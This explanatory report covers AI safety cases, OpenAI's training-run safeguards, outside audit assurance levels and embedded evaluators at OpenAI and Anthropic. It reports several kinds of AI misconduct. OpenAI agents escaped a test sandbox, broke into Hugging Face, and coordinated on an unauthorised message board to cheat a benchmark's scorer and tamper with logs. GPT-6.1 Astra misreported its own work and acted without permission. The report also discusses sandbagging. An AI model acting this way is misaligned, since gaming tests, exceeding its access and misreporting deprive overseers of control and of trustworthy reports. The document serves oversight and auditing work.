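The safety case depends on the model lacking abilities that the developer is working to build. An agent that understands its situation is more useful. Customers also have ordinary reasons to want planning, creativity and an understanding of what other people believe, but stealth draws on the first two and deception on the third. Better models may also be better at sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. If so, a model's failure on a capability test is weaker evidence that it lacks the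 ability than the same failure was a year earlier.

The argument can fail even if the model stays the same. Step 2 assumes that people watch the model about as closely as they watch employees. If staff come to trust the model's work and stop reading it carefully, the model needs less stealth to get something past them. The reviewers suspect that DeepMind has mixed an argument about the model's inability with one about human control.

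Barrett and colleagues therefore want a safety case to list the events that would force a reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in test scores, a wider deployment or news of a new threat. DeepMind's four-month limit is too loose for this because it isn't tied to anything measurable. It is also too short for proper scrutiny. A three-month review would have taken up most of it even if the work had begun on the day of publication, and this review came out almost a year after the case.

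### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Developers usually make safety claims about a finished model, but an AI agent can do damage before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. In September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. The proposal applies only to this stage, not to a model's use inside the company or by customers, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. The documentation would cover three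 kinds of safeguard:

- **Alignment:** how staff checked the training tasks and graders so that the model doesn't earn rewards by cheating. Developers should also track evaluation awareness and set levels at which it blocks further work.
- **Containment:** how well the sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run, hold up when partly trained models try to escape. Records of what agents did should be tamper-proof.
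- **Monitoring:** whether a live system catches known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the training run should pause automatically.

The rules about people are closer to what Barrett and colleagues want. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, another team member writes a "dissent report" that looks for flaws in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. A board committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately.

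IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that senior managers would also answer for the case in their performance reviews, and that staff would have to be able to trace where a misaligned model's output had gone, for example into another model's training data. After a serious incident, the company should publish its findings and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. But the guidelines provide for only people inside the company and auditors to read the safety case itself, so the public could not examine it as Barrett's team examined DeepMind's.

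OpenAI committed to less than the word "required" suggests. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, and promised a framework without giving a date. But it said it was already putting the guidelines into practice. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Its safety advisory group and the board committee "may" examine those decisions, which leaves open when they will.

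OpenAI's case relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training, when the company is least sure of a model's aims. The case doesn't depend on the model being incapable, but it can also lapse, because a sandbox that held one model may not hold a stronger one. To address this, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out, so the test gets harder as the models improve. It also says it now cuts frontier training off from the live internet.

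thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but wouldn't add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. The second change seems especially useful, because a company that counts only successful escapes learns little about how often its models try.

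### Test results that stopped a release

On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive, in that it didn't always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

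The new model had improved at finishing tasks without stopping early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permissions. A test that counted only finished tasks could have rated this model as an improvement.

Outsiders know which behaviours got worse, but not by how much. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the *Journal* didn't name the two safety evaluations on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse. In Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Jain says that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but not where the bar was. Readers therefore can't tell how narrowly GPT-6.1 Astra failed, or how comfortably GPT-6 Astra, which customers were already using, had passed.

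OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is some evidence, though not very strong, against Stein-Perlman's expectation that test results would have little influence on releases. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision as routine on the grounds that the model wouldn't have been good for users. An agent that misreports its own work is a worse product as well as a less safe one. OpenAI would have given up more by shelving a model that customers loved but attackers could exploit.

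### Bias, paperwork and acceptable risk

A company that writes its own safety case has already built the model and wants to use it, so its staff may give too much weight to evidence that supports release. To counter this confirmation bias, Barrett and colleagues adopt the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's idea that reviewers should start by trying to show that the system is unsafe. OpenAI's dissent reports apply the same idea inside the company, although the dissenter and the team that wrote the case work for the same employer. Critics can also be biased, since six people who spend three months looking for gaps will surely find some. The review shows that DeepMind's published argument was too weak for a decision with such high stakes, but it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

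A safety case can also become paperwork that staff produce to satisfy a rule. Barrett and colleagues warn that having one doesn't mean the people in charge understand the risks. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where layers of safeguards keep one person's mistake from causing a catastrophe.

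The engineers reply that reviewers should check whether a safety case affects what people do. An automatic pause after an unanswered alert is a good sign, because it stops the run when staff don't do what the case says they will. Outside scrutiny also helps. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that the four assessors OpenAI brought in that November are meant to complement its safety cases. But one round of Barrett's review took about four person-months. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within two months of GPT-6 Astra, so reviewers who start when a model is finished will usually be too late.

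The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has agreed how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide what is unacceptable. DeepMind has written that society should decide which harms count as severe. Barrett and colleagues reply that until society does, the developer has to state the scale of harm its case covers, because no one can review a claim without knowing what it rules out. They wrote their own definition, drawing on a New York law and a British government risk scale, and a developer could do the same.

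OpenAI has since suggested common limits for the whole industry. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They would base the levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published. Even a reliable figure would measure capability, not harm, so it could be used to decide when a company must give the public a safety case but not how much risk is acceptable.

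## What a rigorous outside audit would involve

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could criticise its reasoning but could not check how closely the company monitors its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which outsiders would check such things. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before founding AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes these audits. The paper has more than 40 other authors, who don't necessarily agree with all of it. Some work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that companies might hire as auditors. Two work for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that also helps fund AVERI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. These people know auditing well, but some of them would benefit if there were more audits.

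### Audits and ordinary tests

Brundage and colleagues define auditing as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, says of its model Teal 2, "Our safeguards keep misuse risk low." Anyone with an account can send Teal 2 some harmful requests and count the refusals. If the model answers one, that is evidence against the claim, but if it refuses them all, the tester still doesn't know whether some customers have a version with fewer filters, whether anyone at Larkfield reads the alerts, or whether a thief could copy the model and run it without the filters.

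The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, failures of information security, and what Brundage and colleagues call "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that it covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm.

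### Why audit the whole company

An auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and they describe four ways to make one:

- The auditor tests the flagship product and misses a riskier version, such as a preview for partners or an internal research model.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or the model's standing instructions after the audit, so the result no longer applies.
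- Each part is safe alone, but the combination isn't, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat carries them out as an agent.
- The public product is secure, but the stored model isn't.

An audit that tests only the public version of a model can understate how often attacks succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers succeed once in 1,000 attempts against the public version of Teal 2 and once in 20 against a partner version with fewer filters. If 2% of attempts go through the partner version, it accounts for about half of the successes. An auditor who tested only the public version would therefore estimate the success rate at about half its true value. The estimate would be further off if attackers learned that the partner version was easier and used it more.

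Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware matters partly because a large amount of unexplained computing could mean the company has trained a model it hasn't disclosed. Governance includes who can approve a release and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners.

To check Larkfield's claim, an auditor would need to test Teal 2 with and without its safeguards. Logs and incident reports would show how the safeguards performed in use. The auditor would also want the company's test results, its records of computing use, minutes of the meetings where managers approved the release, and interviews with staff, who may describe a process differently from the official document.

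Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks, so auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and the company could divide the most sensitive material among several people. The auditor's test questions need protection too, because a company that sees them could train its next model on them. OpenMined develops software that keeps both sides' secrets and has tested it with Anthropic and AISI, but so far only on small models that aren't in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

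Broader audits are also harder to do well. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the paper, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluators can't yet test even the simplest kind of AI effectively. Moving from one model to a whole system, and then to many interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the results. A test of one model still isn't a good guide to a company's overall risk, but the added variation means that a conclusion about the whole company will depend more on the auditor's judgement.

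### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident people can be in an auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at the highest assurance level that a company's safeguards are terrible.

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, the auditor spends a few weeks, or at most a few months, on one AI system. The company provides access to several versions through an interface like the one customers use, but with the option to turn filters off. It also supplies a limited set of internal documents and some interviews. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities and some red teaming, but takes most of the company's statements on trust. This is enough to find obvious failures, but not abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal. Brundage and colleagues guess that such an audit would cost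 $300,000 to $600,000.

AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. The auditor reviews samples of training and testing logs, the company's safety cases and its decision records, and interviews staff in several departments. The auditor also repeats some of the company's tests, looks for sandbagging and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. The conclusion depends mainly on this direct evidence, but the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

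Sampling is much better at finding general sloppiness than rare misconduct. Suppose Larkfield's managers have approved 200 exceptions to its filter rules, and the auditor checks 20 of them at random. If 40 of the approvals were improper, the auditor has about a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only four were, the auditor will miss all four about 65% of the time. Sampling also can't find the worst cases if managers kept them out of the records.

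AAL-3, or high assurance, is meant to catch most concealment. The lead auditor stays for several years and can examine any decision and any model, including the model's internal workings and training data. Automated monitoring tracks changes, and auditors review large training runs and releases as they happen. The assurance still depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

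At AAL-4, or very high assurance, auditors assume that the company will cheat if it can. Several independent teams make surprise inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers, and use logs and hardware that reveal tampering. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as checking whether American and Chinese companies are keeping to an agreement between their governments. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year.

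The table shows what an honest auditor might say about Larkfield's claim if everything went well. (The wording is invented, but the limits come from the paper.)

| Level | What the auditor could say | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | In four weeks of testing, we found no reliable way to make Teal 2 help with a serious attack. Larkfield tells us that customers get the same filters. | A more skilled attacker might succeed, or Larkfield's statement might be false. |
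| AAL-2 | We repeated a sample of Larkfield's safeguard tests and got similar results. The model we tested is the one on sale, and staff acted on the alerts we sampled. | There may be problems outside the samples, or models we don't know about. |
| AAL-3 | We have monitored every major release for two years, including internal ones. The safeguards stayed on, and we found no large undisclosed training run. | Someone may have tampered with the monitoring itself. |
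| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs and hardware checks show that Larkfield isn't running Teal 2 without its safeguards, even if it tried to hide this from us. | Larkfield may have used a method of evasion that nobody knows about. |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best current practice reached AAL-1. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and those with more access rarely had longer than a few weeks. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of 2026 if companies invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but called both dates uncertain.

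The paper is inconsistent about whether AAL-1 counts as an audit. It states that frontier AI auditing as defined there "does not yet exist", but it also counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. The definition requires deep access, and AAL-1 auditors get little. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such work wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields. A company that advertised Teal 2 as "independently audited" after four weeks of testing would be following the paper's vocabulary, but most customers would probably imagine something closer to AAL-3.

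### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the paper's independence rules, a lead auditor couldn't own shares in the company, and other team members would have to disclose theirs. Auditors couldn't sell the company consulting services, and anyone who moved between the auditor and the company would have to wait before working on an audit. The fee couldn't depend on the result. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not change its conclusions. AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, already includes some of these rules and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

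An audit firm should also avoid depending heavily on any one client. Other professions often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that this would work for frontier AI. Even if every client paid the same, a firm would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and there are few frontier companies. The firm could take on other kinds of work, or the limit could be higher.

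Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, show what can happen when a company largely certifies itself. According to the paper, American regulators let Boeing approve 96% of the aircraft's parts. In an internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from managers.

An outside auditor can come under similar pressure if the company pays for the audit and can hire someone else next time. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that competing auditors will always put speed and cost ahead of safety. His main example is the agencies that rated packages of loans before the 2008 financial crash. Banks paid for the ratings, and if one agency wouldn't give a package the top grade, the bank went to another. The government had certified these agencies, so accreditation alone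 didn't solve the problem.

Brundage and colleagues share this worry. They want government to back an "auditor of auditors" that could inspect audits, repeat some of them and revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. They also discuss having insurers, customers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy pay for audits, but they think there is too little evidence to recommend any of these options, and ask for progress by the end of 2026. They require funding from someone other than the company only at AAL-3 and above. At the two levels they recommend for now, Larkfield could hire and pay its own auditor, so Scholl's objection applies to most audits likely to happen soon. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a single body that would provide both accreditation and funding.

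### What accounting has and AI safety lacks

Financial audits are the precedent that Brundage and colleagues develop furthest. These audits show that outsiders can examine a company's most sensitive records and publish a conclusion that investors rely on. Financial auditors check a company's published accounts and its internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and theft. Brundage and colleagues compare a system card to the accounts, and a company's safety and security measures to the controls.

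Financial auditing also shows how outside audits can fail. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting for it, and ended up auditing work it had helped design. Even honest financial auditors have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. They promise only "reasonable assurance", though much of the public believes that an audit rules out fraud.

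An accountant can check whether a company has recorded its income according to agreed rules, but there are no such rules for defining or measuring the "low" misuse risk that Larkfield claims. One auditor might accept the claim because an expert needs a week to get past the filters, while another might want an estimate of how many people could be hurt. Both could carry out a careful AAL-2 audit, find the same facts and reach opposite verdicts.

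Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no generally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Auditors can use a company's own policy, but then a company with a weak policy passes easily. A higher assurance level doesn't help, since an AAL-4 auditor could establish beyond reasonable doubt that Larkfield had followed a reckless policy. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors apply the law and industry best practice, but they find that existing regulations contain few substantive standards and that best practice is still developing. They mention proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies work out how companies can stay below it, without endorsing any particular version.

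Another difference is that annual accounts cover a fixed period, while Larkfield could change a filter the day after its audit. Accountants have established ways to decide how large an error has to be before it matters, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change to an AI system should trigger a new audit. Under the paper's proposal, an audit certificate, like a safety case, would lapse or drop to a lower level after a significant change to the model, its safeguards or the way customers access it.

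### Whom the audits would protect

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important ways that AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. The Center, which works on technology and civil rights, cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. It says the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Brundage and colleagues wrote their paper eight months before this warning, but parts of it are relevant to each concern.

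A rigorous outside audit would cover the whole company, and the auditors would be free to widen its scope when they find something unexpected. Otherwise, a company can meet the formal requirements of a narrow audit while leaving critical risks unexamined.

Their answer to the second is only partial. They include self-harm and emotional dependence, which companies' policies cover only in part, but leave out gradual changes such as people losing skills or jobs because of AI. They also exclude companies that merely use someone else's model. An employer that used a tool built on Teal 2 to reject job applicants unfairly would therefore be outside the audit, even if Larkfield passed at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues say separate audits for particular industries and uses should cover such cases.

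On the third, they oppose giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors, which they think would leave almost everyone worse off. They would consider narrow protection for misuse that a company couldn't plausibly have prevented even with best practices. But a weak audit could protect a company without any such law. The paper counts evidence for use in court among the benefits of being audited, and a company could show a judge a favourable AAL-1 report as easily as one from a thorough audit, so the judge would need to know how little an AAL-1 auditor checks.

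### Trials since the proposal

Companies have usually described a more limited role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, wrote in August 2025 that outside assessments could confirm particular safety claims and complement the companies' own work "where appropriate". In a September 2026 accord with the White House, six companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR reports that this work still has no uniform set of rules.

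In a more ambitious review from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices and could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities.

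This trial doesn't fit neatly into one assurance level. The researchers' access was closer to AAL-2, but they had only three weeks, as in AAL-1, and examined one system instead of the whole company. The four assessors OpenAI brought in that November have more time, with Apollo Research planning to keep six people there for four months, according to thezvi.

The public also learned less from the trial than Brundage and colleagues would want. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't disclose what it removed on their own. The paper's proposal would require an auditor to confirm that a public summary was fair. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its deployed safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. An AAL-2 auditor would have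 to test them before telling the public that they worked.

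## Outside assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In the same summer as that trial, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its internal records of a real failure, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each arranged for outside assessors to work inside the company for longer periods. The terms vary a good deal and affect how much a reader can conclude from what the assessors publish.

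### The Hugging Face inquiry

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days' work on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, was working for METR under contract.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI was running in separate sandboxes, had been using an unauthorised shared message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), who posted a summary under the same title, within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test, ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

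This differs from OpenAI's first account. In July, the company reported that its agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents that could already cheat on the whole test probably had less use for the solutions than for information about the scorer. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would not give agents less reason to target the scorer.

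The inquiry had serious limits. OpenAI had planned for only two days on site and then invited the team back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports. To read them all in the six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read nearly 4,000 a day. The investigators instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote in August that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

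Wijk and colleagues state at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. METR used nearly the same wording in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models. Readers can't see the redacted passages, but they can at least learn from these statements whether the investigators thought the passages mattered.

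METR writes in *Featured Research*, a list of its projects, that it accepts no payment for such work, although companies including OpenAI have given it access and tokens. In the proposal that The Decoder describes, METR asked for much more than it got at OpenAI. It wanted independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents. They would also run the models involved and analyse their training data to find the causes of the misbehaviour, which could hardly be done in six days.

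### The September pledges

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay that asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

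Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the accord commits it to "independent assessments of our safety controls". This is a much weaker promise than Altman's, because a company could arguably keep it by showing an outsider a few documents for a week. Altman's pledge would require giving outsiders something close to a staff member's view of the company.

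In the same month, researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* later reported more than 200 signatories for what appears to be the same letter.

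The letter says AI companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them. It doesn't rule out paying evaluators, but no payment may depend on the findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control, and should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. The signatories also suggested that each company admit several evaluation groups and give all of them the same access as its own safety staff.

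### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and Balesni had also worked on the inquiry.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

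OpenAI disputes this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that all three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said the company's investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI also agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers.

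Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not said publicly what the three disclosed and says it generally keeps employment matters private. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to answer an investigator's questions may break a confidentiality rule in good faith, especially if nobody has clearly defined what the investigator is allowed to know. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, expects the dismissals to discourage open discussion whether or not they were justified. That seems right, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong will find it safest to tell assessors as little as possible.

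### What Anthropic has arranged

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Anthropic said in September that embedded specialists would get access "comparable to an employee's". In October, Anthropic said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

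Anthropic announced the METR arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

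Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but aims to share it after an internal review if there is a good enough reason. The evaluators' work is also hidden from their METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

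The arrangement is part of a system with three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Known evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What a narrow investigation needs | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

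SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Because SecureBio is in the first tier, Anthropic could stop it from publishing an unfavourable review. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

These terms came out of hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The fear has some basis, since METR's *Updates* include an August notice about two security incidents at METR itself. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its systems from outside. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

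Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners, for one thing, and the teams also differ in size. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He thinks people with an employee's access will get an employee's volume of documents and spend most of their time keeping up. The Hugging Face inquiry supports his argument, since three people couldn't read all the messages from a single incident. But six people can do a good job on a few well-chosen questions, as long as nobody treats their silence about everything else as approval.

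### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. They are the best evidence so far of how inside access can improve an assessment and how much redactions can limit it, though they came before the embedded scheme. METR worked on the larger report from 12 August to 29 October, using data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

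METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, and called that figure very uncertain too.

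METR also saw polls on the company's Slack in which employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It treated these as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

These results bear on a safety claim in the Opus 5.5 model report, that AI had not brought about a sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace. If the old pace was 1, the new one is 1.9, and 80% of the increase came from AI, then AI added about 0.7, less than the 1 needed for a doubling. At the top of the interval, with a pace of 2.8, AI would have added about 1.4, which is more than a doubling. METR's figures therefore don't refute the claim, but they make it look much less secure. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't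 describing its official position, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

An outsider with only public data would probably have missed some of this. The model report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR also compared the public August Risk Report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

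But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

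That argument is reasonable, and it would apply to almost any good evidence about what makes AI research faster. Vishwarupe and colleagues would probably put METR's conclusions in their controlled tier, which allows strong but qualified claims. But METR wasn't very sure what the evidence meant. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work. Other experts, who can't see the data, might have interpreted it differently.

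### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four research organisations that study how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model. OpenAI was under some pressure by then, since California sued it over its safety practices at about the same time.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Who reads the results first, and what the public gets |
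|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions before Apollo publishes two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | OpenAI redacts confidential information before publication |
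| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests, results, safety-case documents and approved staff | OpenAI redacts first; the public gets no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through analysis of model internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |

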